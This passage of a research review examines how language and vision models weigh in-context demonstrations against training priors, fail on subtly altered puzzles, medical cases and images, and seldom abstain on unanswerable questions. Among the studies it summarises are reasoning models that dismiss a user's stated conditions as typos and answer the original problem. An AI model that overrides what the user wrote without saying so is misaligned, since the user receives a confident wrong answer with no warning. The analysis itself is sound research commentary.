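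After eight reversed demonstrations, Llama gave the reversed label most of the time. Mistral 7B gave it on 63% of another set of film reviews, but Gemma 3 4B gave it on only 18% of the first set. A model that fully adopted the reversed rule would give it on about 92%, so Krishna Kumar is right that none of the models reversed the labels reliably. But Llama's answers were still changing quickly at eight demonstrations, a quarter of the number Wei and colleagues used, so the results don't show where the change would have stopped.

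Tasks with more than two labels gave a different result. For these, Krishna Kumar replaced each label in the demonstrations with the next one in a cycle, so that "world" became "sports" and "sports" became "business". The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the replacement label for only 21% of news articles, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. It gave the true label for 44% and some other label for 35%, so the demonstrations had disrupted its usual labeling without teaching it the new rule.

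In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) reached a more positive conclusion with even smaller models, of about a billion parameters. They compared transformers with state-space models, which compress what they have read into a running summary, and with hybrids of the two. In tasks such as recognising hate speech, they consistently replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, both in the demonstrations and in the scoring. All the models did better with these demonstrations than with none.

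This is consistent with Krishna Kumar's data, because Wang, Tse and Zhu measured how much scores improved. A model that uses the ordinary rule starts with a low score when the scoring is reversed. Its score could rise from 10% to 40%, for example, while it still gave the ordinary answer most of the time. They found that demonstrations moved every model towards the new rule, as they did with Llama.

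### Separating the prior from the demonstrations

Log-odds make it easier to see how a prior and a set of demonstrations combine, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used log-odds to compare Qwen3 models of four sizes. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations of a two-way distinction, such as sentences about animals versus food. The labels had their usual meanings in one version and were swapped in the other.

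The researchers measured the log-odds in favour of the demonstrated label. With ordinary labels, word meaning and the demonstrations pull the same way, so the result is R + P, where R is the part that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows word meaning. With swapped labels they pull in opposite directions, and the result is R − P. Half the sum of the two results gives R, and half the difference gives P. The figures use natural logarithms:

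| Parameters | R (demonstrations) | P (word meaning) | R − P (swapped labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Larger models had a stronger prior, but the influence of the demonstrations grew faster with model size. The smallest model was almost exactly balanced between the two, while the largest favoured the demonstrated label by nearly 3 to 1. If every demonstration counted equally, the smallest model would need about 12 to offset its prior and the largest about nine. The change with size is gradual, but a test that only counts right and wrong answers can make it look sudden, because many answers flip when the demonstrations start to outweigh the prior.

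Any two numbers can be split this way, so the split alone doesn't prove that a model handles the two influences separately. To test this, Gao and Gao also disabled parts of the network. In the 4-billion model, a set of 189 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, preserved nearly all of R, while much of P depended on other parts. The two influences still aren't fully independent. With invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion model's log-odds were 2.43, well below the 3.90 that demonstrations contributed when the labels were real words.

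A prompt can also override what a model knows without teaching it any rule. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) showed six small models eight demonstrations that all had the label "cat", then gave them short descriptions of cats and dogs to label. Accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to between 0% and 12%. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words instead, the models still gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words. The first result could be reasonable, since eight identical labels are some evidence that the answer is always "cat", but the mixed nonsense words didn't suggest any such rule.

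Small models therefore readily take the list of possible answers from the prompt, even when the prompt gives no usable rule for choosing between them. They are slower to change which familiar answer goes with which input. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the set of labels mattered more than whether each label was correct.

### A stated premise instead of demonstrations

A prompt can also contradict training directly, in a single sentence. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked models to reason from such premises. For example, they asked a model to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and then asked whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The model had to accept the premise and combine it with stored knowledge about cacti.

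GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered at least 90% of the yes-or-no questions correctly when the premise agreed with what they had learned in training, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the premise contradicted it. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't solve the problem, and fine-tuning it on 160 examples helped only slightly.

These results are weaker evidence for a dominant prior than they first appear. Yamin and colleagues describe answers that switched between the stored fact and the premise, whereas a model with a dominant prior should keep giving the stored answer. The questions could also be ambiguous. In one prompt, they asked whether the conclusion followed "logically" but also invited the model to extrapolate beyond the context, and they didn't specify whether the premise replaced the usual effects of rain or added to them. The model also received only a single premise,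 with no worked example of how to apply it, so the study doesn't show how demonstrations would have affected the answers.

### Pictures of three-legged peacocks

A wrong answer in any of these experiments could come from a strong prior or a missing ability. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two, using models that take both images and text. When such a model is shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible, it often answers two.

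The researchers used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Each task had "real" images, in which the usual answer was correct, and counterfactual images, such as a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign, in which it was wrong.

The researchers made the counterfactual images by changing only the property in question. An image generator had also produced or redrawn the "real" images, so a model couldn't infer the answer from artificial-looking details. Two people then labelled every image without knowing the intended answer, and an image was kept only if both chose that answer. Of 936 candidate counterfactual images, 510 passed, alongside 650 real ones.

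The demonstrations used other images from the same task. For a peacock, they might include a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot. Each possible answer appeared about equally often, and real and counterfactual images were mixed as evenly as possible. The demonstrations therefore showed that the task was to look at the picture, but they didn't contain the answer for the peacock.

With 16 demonstrations, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 percentage points on counterfactual images and by only 2.9 on real ones. For the 32B version, the changes were +15.1 and −1.6. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and their gains were less specific to counterfactual images. The changes by task, in percentage points, were as follows:

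| Task | 8B, counterfactual | 8B, real | 235B, counterfactual | 235B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg counting | +8.6 | 0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +6.7 | +3.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +4.8 | +7.5 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | −11.5 | +0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Relative position | −3.4 | +7.8 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The 235B model's five counterfactual gains average about 23 points, so the overall figure of 27.2 may be somewhat high. The contrast with real images is large with either figure.

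### Why the design separates a prior from a missing ability

A model shown a real image of a peacock can give the right number of legs by counting them or by recalling that peacocks have two. On a counterfactual image, where the number of legs has been changed, only counting works. A model that fails there may be unable to count the legs, or it may be relying on what it knows about peacocks. A few examples in the prompt are unlikely to teach a model to see legs, so if they correct the error, the model probably had the ability and wasn't using it. Bilalić and colleagues applied similar reasoning when they moved one bishop to show that their chess experts could find the shorter win.

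The real images control for anything else the demonstrations might teach, such as the answer format, which should help equally on both kinds of image. Qwen3-VL 32B started at 86.9% on real images and had room to improve, so the small change on those images isn't just due to scores already being near 100%.

A model could not have achieved the colour results just by learning from the demonstrations to avoid the usual answer, without looking any more carefully. With six colours to choose from, a model that ruled out the usual one and guessed would be right 20% of the time, but the 32B model rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on counterfactual images. Further controls rule out longer prompts as the cause. On leg counting, the 32B model scored 32.1% without demonstrations and 54.4% with 16, but only 28.4% when the demonstrations contained blank images.

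The direction task has the largest gain, but it is less convincing because all its counterfactual images show objects facing up or down, and none of its real images do. The model may have learned from the demonstrations that "up" and "down" were likely answers, although every prompt already listed them as options. The other tasks don't depend on this comparison.

Wang and colleagues also used *attention*, the weight a transformer gives each earlier token when it produces the next one, to see which parts of the image the models drew on. They identified image tokens that the network represented as "peacock" and others that it represented as "leg". After 16 demonstrations, attention to the "peacock" tokens fell and attention to the "leg" tokens rose in all four models examined.

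This shift doesn't guarantee better answers, since it also appeared in the 4B model, whose accuracy improved much less. A more direct test, with no demonstrations in the prompt, blocked the animal-identity tokens while the model produced its answer. The 32B model's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3% on leg counting and from 80.3% to 95.3% on colour. Blocking an equal number of other image tokens at random lowered leg-counting accuracy and raised colour accuracy by only 3.5 points. So recognising the animal was causing some of the errors.

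Demonstrations helped much less when models were weak at counting. Gains on counterfactual images were smaller for animals with four or five legs, whose legs are harder to count. The researchers then removed the animals and asked models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task where no learned fact suggests an answer. Demonstrations did not consistently help, and for some counts, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower with them than without them.

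Weak counting also limits what the leg results can show. With 16 demonstrations, the 32B model counted correctly in only 35.8% of counterfactual animal images, up from 4.2%. The improvement is evidence that a prior was suppressing some of the model's ability to count, but the remaining errors could come from the prior or from weak counting. Even when demonstrations don't help, the model may still have the ability, because different demonstrations might have brought it out.

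### What could reconcile the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure. Krishna Kumar's override rate could never show a reversal, and the improvement that Wang, Tse and Zhu measured can be large long before a model has switched to the reversed rule. The underlying data consistently show that even small models usually move some way towards a reversed two-label rule. The number of demonstrations also matters, because a model may only partly make a change with eight that it would complete with 32.

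Scale changes the balance between the demonstrations and the prior, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will follow either one. Gao and Gao found that the influence of both grew with scale within one family of models. In the image experiments, small models seemed to make little use of the demonstrations' content. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels of 32 demonstrations in a task with simple shapes, the 235B model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2B model's barely changed.

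Accuracy without demonstrations is a poor measure of how strong the prior is. On one of Krishna Kumar's tasks, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored only 40.6% without demonstrations. Eight demonstrations with reversed labels raised its accuracy on the *true* labels to 71.6%. They apparently helped the model recognise the task, which it then did using the rule it had already learned.

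How much a model can learn from each demonstration depends on the task. Swapping two labels is simpler than rotating four, and a long example can make it hard to connect a label with what it describes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a possible case of this in reward models, which score responses by how much people would like them. Reversing the preference labels in the examples changed few of the models' predictions, although the models did use the examples in other ways. The r in the calculation may have been close to 1, in which case even a weak prior would survive many demonstrations.

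Further training can also change the outcome without changing the model's size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. On some datasets, the models could then follow reversed labels much better than chance, although their fine-tuning had included none. Instruction-tuned models could not do this on any dataset. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar benefit from fine-tuning on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" swapped, which was very difficult for models to learn from demonstrations alone.

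But fine-tuning can replace one false assumption with another. Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with a contradictory premise. The premise was irrelevant in a third of the questions. The models learned to use the premise but never learned to ignore it reliably when it was irrelevant. When the researchers instead mixed such questions into the original training, while the models were still learning the facts, accuracy on even the hardest kind approached 100%.

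## Language and vision models on familiar problems that have been changed

A problem can contradict what a model learned in training even without demonstrations. Researchers take a problem that probably appeared many times in the model's training data, change a detail so that the answer is different, and count how often the model gives the old answer. This count is more informative than the total number of errors, because a model that is merely weak at the subject makes many kinds of mistakes.

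### A puzzle with one number changed

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with as few edits as possible. In one of the puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

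The chameleons can't all become the same colour. If a purple chameleon meets a yellow one, the purple and yellow counts each fall by 1 and the maroon count rises by 2. The difference between purple and yellow stays the same, and the other two differences change by 3. The same holds for any other pair, so a difference that isn't a multiple of 3 at the start can never become one. For all the chameleons to share a colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must be zero too. But the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so none of them can reach zero.

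The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a different yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. This changes the answer to yes, and finding it doesn't require remainders. Answering "no" would make sense only with the original numbers.

To check that models could handle the easy logic, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the altered puzzles to new settings. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when they meet a rival. Every model tested did better on the reworded puzzles than on the altered puzzles in their original settings, where models often reused steps from the solutions to the harder, unaltered versions.

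The familiar wording must therefore have caused some of the failures. A model could still reasonably give the old answer, since someone who types a famous puzzle with one number changed may have misremembered it. But then the model should mention the discrepancy, because otherwise a user who meant what they wrote gets a wrong answer with no warning.

### Reasoning models that rewrite the question

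Some models treat the change as the user's mistake. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 easy versions of classic puzzles. One puzzle is to measure 3 gallons with jugs that hold 3, 5, 4 and 2 gallons, which only requires filling the 3-gallon jug. In another, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and calculated the growing Fibonacci sequence that answers the original puzzle. When a prompt stated that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, a model treated the statement as a typing error.

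Jang and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the start of each response showed that the model had understood the altered conditions. The results for the puzzles were as follows:

| Model without / with long reasoning | Solved without | Solved with | Understood without | Understood with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, both modes | 68% | 37% | 84% | 96% |
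| Qwen3-235B, both modes | 65% | 38% | 86% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both modes | 73% | 53% | 89% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54% | 51% | 80% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both modes | 66% | 66% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% | 73% | 98% |

Long reasoning badly hurt the two Qwen3 models, made no difference to Gemini and helped in the last pair, so it isn't harmful in general. The Qwen3 models seem to have understood the conditions and then abandoned them, but the judge was lenient. It only had to find some part of the opening that resembled a step of the correct solution.

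A second measure also suggests that the reasoning drifts toward the original problem. Jang and colleagues checked whether each paragraph of the reasoning was closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In failed attempts by reasoning models, this share grew as the reasoning went on.

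The mathematics problems are weaker evidence, because three of the six printed as samples have faulty answers, and a model could have been marked wrong for solving such problems correctly. One asks for all real x that satisfy (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The listed answers are 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another uses each digit from 1 to 9 once in (a·b·c − d·e·f)/(g·h·i), where a to f are consecutive integers, and asks for the smallest positive value. The worked solution gives 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) is smaller, at 1/84. The third asks for a least value that doesn't exist.

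### Medical cases with one fact swapped

Doctors face altered problems whenever a patient resembles a familiar case in everything but one important fact. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, turned this situation into a test with 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions, covering 49 diseases. They built each pair in four steps:

1. Choose a case from an existing dataset in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival are almost equally probable, with a gap of less than half a percentage point.
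2. Turn the list of symptoms and medical history into a first-person account.
3. Make an altered copy by replacing the facts that favour the correct diagnosis with facts that favour the rival.
4. Ask GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the altered copy points to the rival, and keep the pair if at least two of them agree.

Four doctors then checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them.

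In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain and trouble breathing. In the original, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered version, he has had a blood clot in a deep vein instead, which makes a clot in the lung the better diagnosis. Both versions mention relatives who have had a collapsed lung, and a model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times, getting the altered version wrong.

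The main measure is the *bias trap rate*:

bias trap rate = pairs with the original diagnosed correctly and the same diagnosis repeated for the altered copy ÷ all pairs with the original diagnosed correctly.

The last column of this table comes from dividing the share of pairs that a model got right in both versions by the share of originals that it got right:

| Model | Originals diagnosed correctly | Bias trap rate | New diagnosis correct, if the original was |
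|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B | 44% | 54.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3 235B | 41% | 43.3% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that making models larger doesn't help, and that stronger models become more susceptible because they have stronger expectations. The Qwen3 results only partly support this. The trap rate fell by 11 points between 14 and 32 billion parameters, then stayed level up to 235 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have high trap rates, but their sizes aren't public, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower rate than either.

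Using near-ties also makes the rates hard to interpret. A model that narrowed each case to the right two diseases and then picked one at random would have a trap rate of 50%. Gemini did worse, repeating the old diagnosis three times as often as it found the new one, so the unchanged text clearly pulled it towards the old answer. But a model could also repeat the old diagnosis because it doesn't know how much an earlier clot matters, and the test has no equivalent of the football fans to rule this out.

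Some evidence suggests that the models had the knowledge. Because two of the three judges had to agree, at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini approved each altered copy, although confirming a suggested diagnosis is easier than finding one. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the decisive fact never appeared in its reasoning. In others, GPT-5 mentioned the fact but explained it away.

Chen and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B list the evidence for and against each candidate disease and look up medical facts. This cut its trap rate from 43% to 38%, and adding lessons from solved training cases cut it to 34%. The share of original cases it diagnosed correctly rose much more, from 40% to 69%, so the procedure mainly improved its diagnosis in general.

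### Sums and quiz clues

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* is closer to Luchins's design, because any habit would have to form inside the prompt. It uses six sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which need the full calculation, and six such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the 7s cancel, leaving 5 + 9. If practice on the first kind created a mental set, models should then take more steps on the second kind.

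In one study, GPT-4o and two Llama models were prompted to reason step by step and took an average of three steps on the shortcut sums, with or without practice. The study treats this as a sign of a mental set, because a person needs only one step. But practice can't explain the three steps, since the models took as many without it. The instruction to reason step by step is a simpler explanation.

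Practice also seemed to improve accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, both Llama models' scores on the shortcut sums rose from three out of six to four, and GPT-4o's stayed at four. But three of the twelve answers in the published key are wrong. For example, the key gives 15 for 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, when the answer is 16. If the researchers scored with this key, a model that solved every sum would get four out of six on the shortcut sums and five out of six on the others. GPT-4o got those scores, so it may have solved them all. The study is very weak evidence that language models have mental sets.

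An earlier study, from 2023, tested language models on the Connecting Wall, a round of the British quiz show Only Connect in which players sort words into groups. Some words seem to belong together but don't, and these red herrings can fixate people on a wrong idea. The researchers made two more sets of puzzles to study the effect of the red herrings. This was an early use of the word Einstellung for language models, but the puzzles don't give a model practice with a method that later stops working. A model could also fail simply because it was bad at finding connections between words.

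### Extra legs and extra stripes

Altered pictures give a clearer result, because anyone can see the correct answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed models pictures such as a puma with five legs and an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked them to count. The five models in the main test were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them scored 100% on a set of unaltered pictures. Their average results on the test pictures were as follows:

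| Subject | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | 22% | 43% |

The published average is 17% correct, but this includes the illusions, which are yes-or-no questions that a guesser gets right half the time. The average for the six counting tasks alone is 11%.

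Models can impose a structure they didn't learn in training. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of shapes per square follows a regular pattern except in one square. When models miscounted the shapes in that square, more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

The researchers showed 78 people the pictures for between a fifth of a second and two seconds. With two seconds, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly 94% of the time, so the changes were not too hard to see. With a fifth of a second, they were right only 50% of the time and gave the usual number in 34% of their answers, which shows that people also fall back on what they expect when they have very little time to look.

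Models might miscount an altered animal's legs because they don't detect the extra leg or because later processing overrides it. Vo and colleagues tested this in a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, by training a simple classifier on the output of the part that processes images. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time, but the complete model answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged ones. The information was available, but the rest of the model didn't use it. Learned facts about animals can't be the whole explanation, because the same model could tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

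Hints also showed that a model can mostly stop giving an animal's usual number of legs and still fail to count them. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini one normal and one altered animal as labelled examples, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The usual number fell from 97% of its answers to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, but every altered animal had exactly one extra leg, so it could have added one to the usual number without counting.

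Removing the background, which for animals meant cropping the picture to the legs, raised average accuracy across all the tasks from 17% to 38%. Tripling the resolution of the full pictures added only three points, so the improvement probably came from removing surroundings that prompted the usual answer, not just from making the important part larger. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by more than four points.

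Larger models were more likely to give the expected wrong answer in the two open families that Vo and colleagues compared. The rate rose from 53% to 68% between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. But training made more difference than size. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters but can mark the location of each object it counts, gave the right number of legs for 74% of the altered images.

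### Illusions that aren't there

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) had already applied the same idea to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman drew a version in which one line really was much longer, and made similar look-alikes for nine other illusions. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini misidentified most of the look-alikes as real illusions.

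When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", these three models treated nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. This is less surprising, since a model may accept the user's false premise. The models also reported an illusion in some plain control images that Ullman hadn't designed to resemble one. This suggests a question such as "Which block is brighter?" can be enough to prompt the textbook answer, whatever the picture shows.

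The next generation of models had the same problem. In tests by Vo and colleagues, four of the five models answered 73% to 92% of questions about real illusions correctly, but only 5% to 27% when the picture had been changed to reverse the answer. The fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better on the changed pictures (66%) than on the real illusions (43%).

### What has improved

Most of these scores belong to models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the newest models that Vo and colleagues tested, and GPT-5's gains were uneven. It averaged 31%, well above the 17% of the five earlier models. It counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but legs only 5% of the time, and it did no better than guessing on illusions.

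Related tests on models from 2026 show that progress varies by model. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly all of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected a minority. In Ye's tool-switching test, GPT-5.5 stuck to one combination of tool groups in 9% of the periods after a possible change, compared with between 50% and 66% for the other three models.

A high score from a new model on the existing altered puzzles would prove little, because the puzzles are public and the model may have learned the altered versions in training. Researchers need to make new changes for each generation of models.

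### Comparing models with people

A model can behave like the participants in a psychology experiment because its training data described the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports on seven classic experiments repeated with language-model agents. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and one never appeared. Adding a single sentence that gave the agent a persona sometimes removed or reversed an effect. A model that keeps using a learned method on Luchins's own jar problems might therefore be imitating his participants. The altered chameleon and puma problems are safer tests because they don't look like an experiment on mental set.

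Luchins's participants formed their habit within minutes, while chess players take years. The tests with altered puzzles and pictures are more like the chess experiments, because the models' habit comes from training. But the smothered mate still won the game, whereas the old answer to an altered puzzle is wrong. In this respect the models did worse than Sheridan and Reingold's chess experts, who avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. In Ye's test, the closest match to the jar task, agents did behave like people, in that they developed a routine during the session and some then kept using tools that had stopped working.

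The jar experiments had an untrained control group, but every large language model has probably read the famous puzzles. The reworded puzzles are the best substitute, because they show that the same model can follow the logic when the wording is unfamiliar. Comparing models with and without long reasoning is weaker, because both kinds could have learned the original puzzles. The comparison can show what further training or a longer response adds, but not where the habit began. For habits formed in the session, Ye's matched branches, in which the tools did not change, are a proper control.

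There is little evidence that the error grows with practice in models, as it did in Crooks and McNeil's students. None of these studies varied how often a model had seen the original problem. Vo and colleagues listed their subjects from most to least popular, and accuracy rose from animals to logos, flags and chess pieces. But it fell back to 2% for game boards, and the subjects also differ in how hard they are to count. The larger open models were more biased, which fits the idea that more knowledge creates a stronger habit, but larger models differ from smaller ones in much more than familiarity with the original problem.

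The models' errors partly resemble human errors of attention. Chess players who believed they were looking for a better move kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar one. The reasoning models that Jang and colleagues studied also drifted back towards the familiar solution after apparently understanding the new conditions. Moving one bishop eliminated the problem for the chess players, and removing the background reduced it for vision models. But a transformer's attention has little in common with human gaze besides the name, so changing what the model can use provides better evidence. When Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of an image that identified the animal, models counted its legs more accurately.

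Warnings had mixed effects. Luchins's short warning helped many of his participants, but when Vo and colleagues told models to rely only on what was visible, average accuracy rose by just two points. Hints to follow the stated conditions raised Qwen3-32B's score from 30% to between 36% and 43% on the altered problems that Jang and colleagues took from AIME, a US mathematics contest.

GPT-5.5 responded far more strongly to an instruction about when to switch tools in the test by Ye. The instruction raised its main score from 0.14 to 0.86. This score multiplies together the shares of tool calls that went to the working group of tools after each change, so 1 is perfect. However, the instruction supplied a method, while Luchins's warning only told people to look. The score of 0.14 also overstates how rigid GPT-5.5 was, because the model often called other groups alongside the working one and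 still completed 87% of the turns after its first change to a new group.

Saving the effort of a search doesn't justify reusing a familiar solution on the altered puzzles, because the old answer is wrong and the new solution is usually shorter. Qwen3-32B even did better on the altered AIME problems when Jang and colleagues cut its reasoning off after 2,000 tokens, scoring 51% instead of 30%, because longer reasoning was leading it back to the old solution. It still needed long reasoning for hard problems, and the same limit lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

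With pictures, some models did seem to stop looking too soon. When o4-mini could zoom in and crop, it used these tools on only 30% of the questions that Vo and colleagues asked. It was right about 52% of the time when it used them, compared with 25% overall. It may have used them on easier questions, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. But its behavior resembles that of the chess players who stopped looking for a shorter win after a few seconds.

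## Whether a model can tell that the expected structure is missing

A model can be confident even when the expected structure is missing, because its confidence only compares the possibilities it includes. If all of them are false, one may still fit the data much better than the rest, and the model will give it a probability close to 1. People who stop searching too soon often feel just as sure that nothing is left to find.

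The coin predictor that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 behaves this way, but its losses are a sign that something is wrong. Once it has settled on 0.8, its expected loss is 0.72 bits a toss, but its average loss on a fair coin is 1.32. Over 50 tosses, that is about 66 bits instead of the expected 36. If the bias really were 0.8, the total would rarely be more than 11 bits away from 36, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

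Bayesian updating doesn't include this comparison. It measures which of the two biases fits the data better, not whether either fits well. A separate check could detect that neither fits well, but it would not correct the forecasts.

The check can also miss a false assumption. It would not have detected Feder and Urbanke's shuffled labels, where the ideal predictor's expected loss matched its actual loss. Comparing the loss with its usual level would work better there. For the more predictable dials, their figures imply a loss of about 3.2 bits per token on ordinary sequences and 5.4 on shuffled ones. But this comparison would also flag a sequence that was merely harder to predict.

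A language model that answers a question writes its own continuation, so no later observation, such as another toss, contradicts it. Researchers therefore test it differently, by asking questions that have no answer. Exam questions nearly always have one, and reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards finding it, so a model could easily come to rely on questions having answers.

### Questions with a missing premise

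For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 990 flawed questions. Some ask for the value of a formula with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Others describe someone's cookies and then ask about pencils. For the largest set, the researchers deleted one number from each of 582 school word problems, so each flawed question in that set has a sound version. A model counted as abstaining if it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing number.

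| Model | Tokens, sound version | Tokens, number missing | Abstained, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all wrote much more when the number was missing. Two of them abstained far less often than the other models, but o1 did slightly better than either, so reasoning at length doesn't always prevent abstention.

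These models differ in many ways besides reasoning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison between two reasoning models and the ordinary models they were trained from. It used 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Size made almost no difference to abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

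Two pairs of models are a small sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of the model Tülu 3 saved at successive stages of its training, and found that it abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, after which it wrote longer responses and abstained less. A plausible reason is that such training rewards definite answers and rarely includes questions for which declining to answer is right.

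Some questions in AbstentionBench do not lack a structure, such as those that ask for opinions or whose answers changed after the model's training. The questions with deleted information are the closest match to the false assumptions discussed here.

### Results from 2026

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while their instruction-tuned counterparts on average did better on the unanswerable ones.

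The researchers also tested people. The 83 participants whose data they analysed identified unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison with the models probably favours the people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models wrote free responses.

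In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". The right answer was among the other four options in one version and was replaced by a wrong answer in the other.

Removing the right answer increased abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (36% to 47%) and ChatGPT Astra (63% to 74%). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained, whether or not the right answer was present.

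Astra's results are the most informative. It often abstained when the right answer was among the options, and its scores imply that it chose a wrong option only about 3% of the time. That rose to 26% when the right answer was removed. In many of those cases, it seems to have assumed that one of the options was correct.

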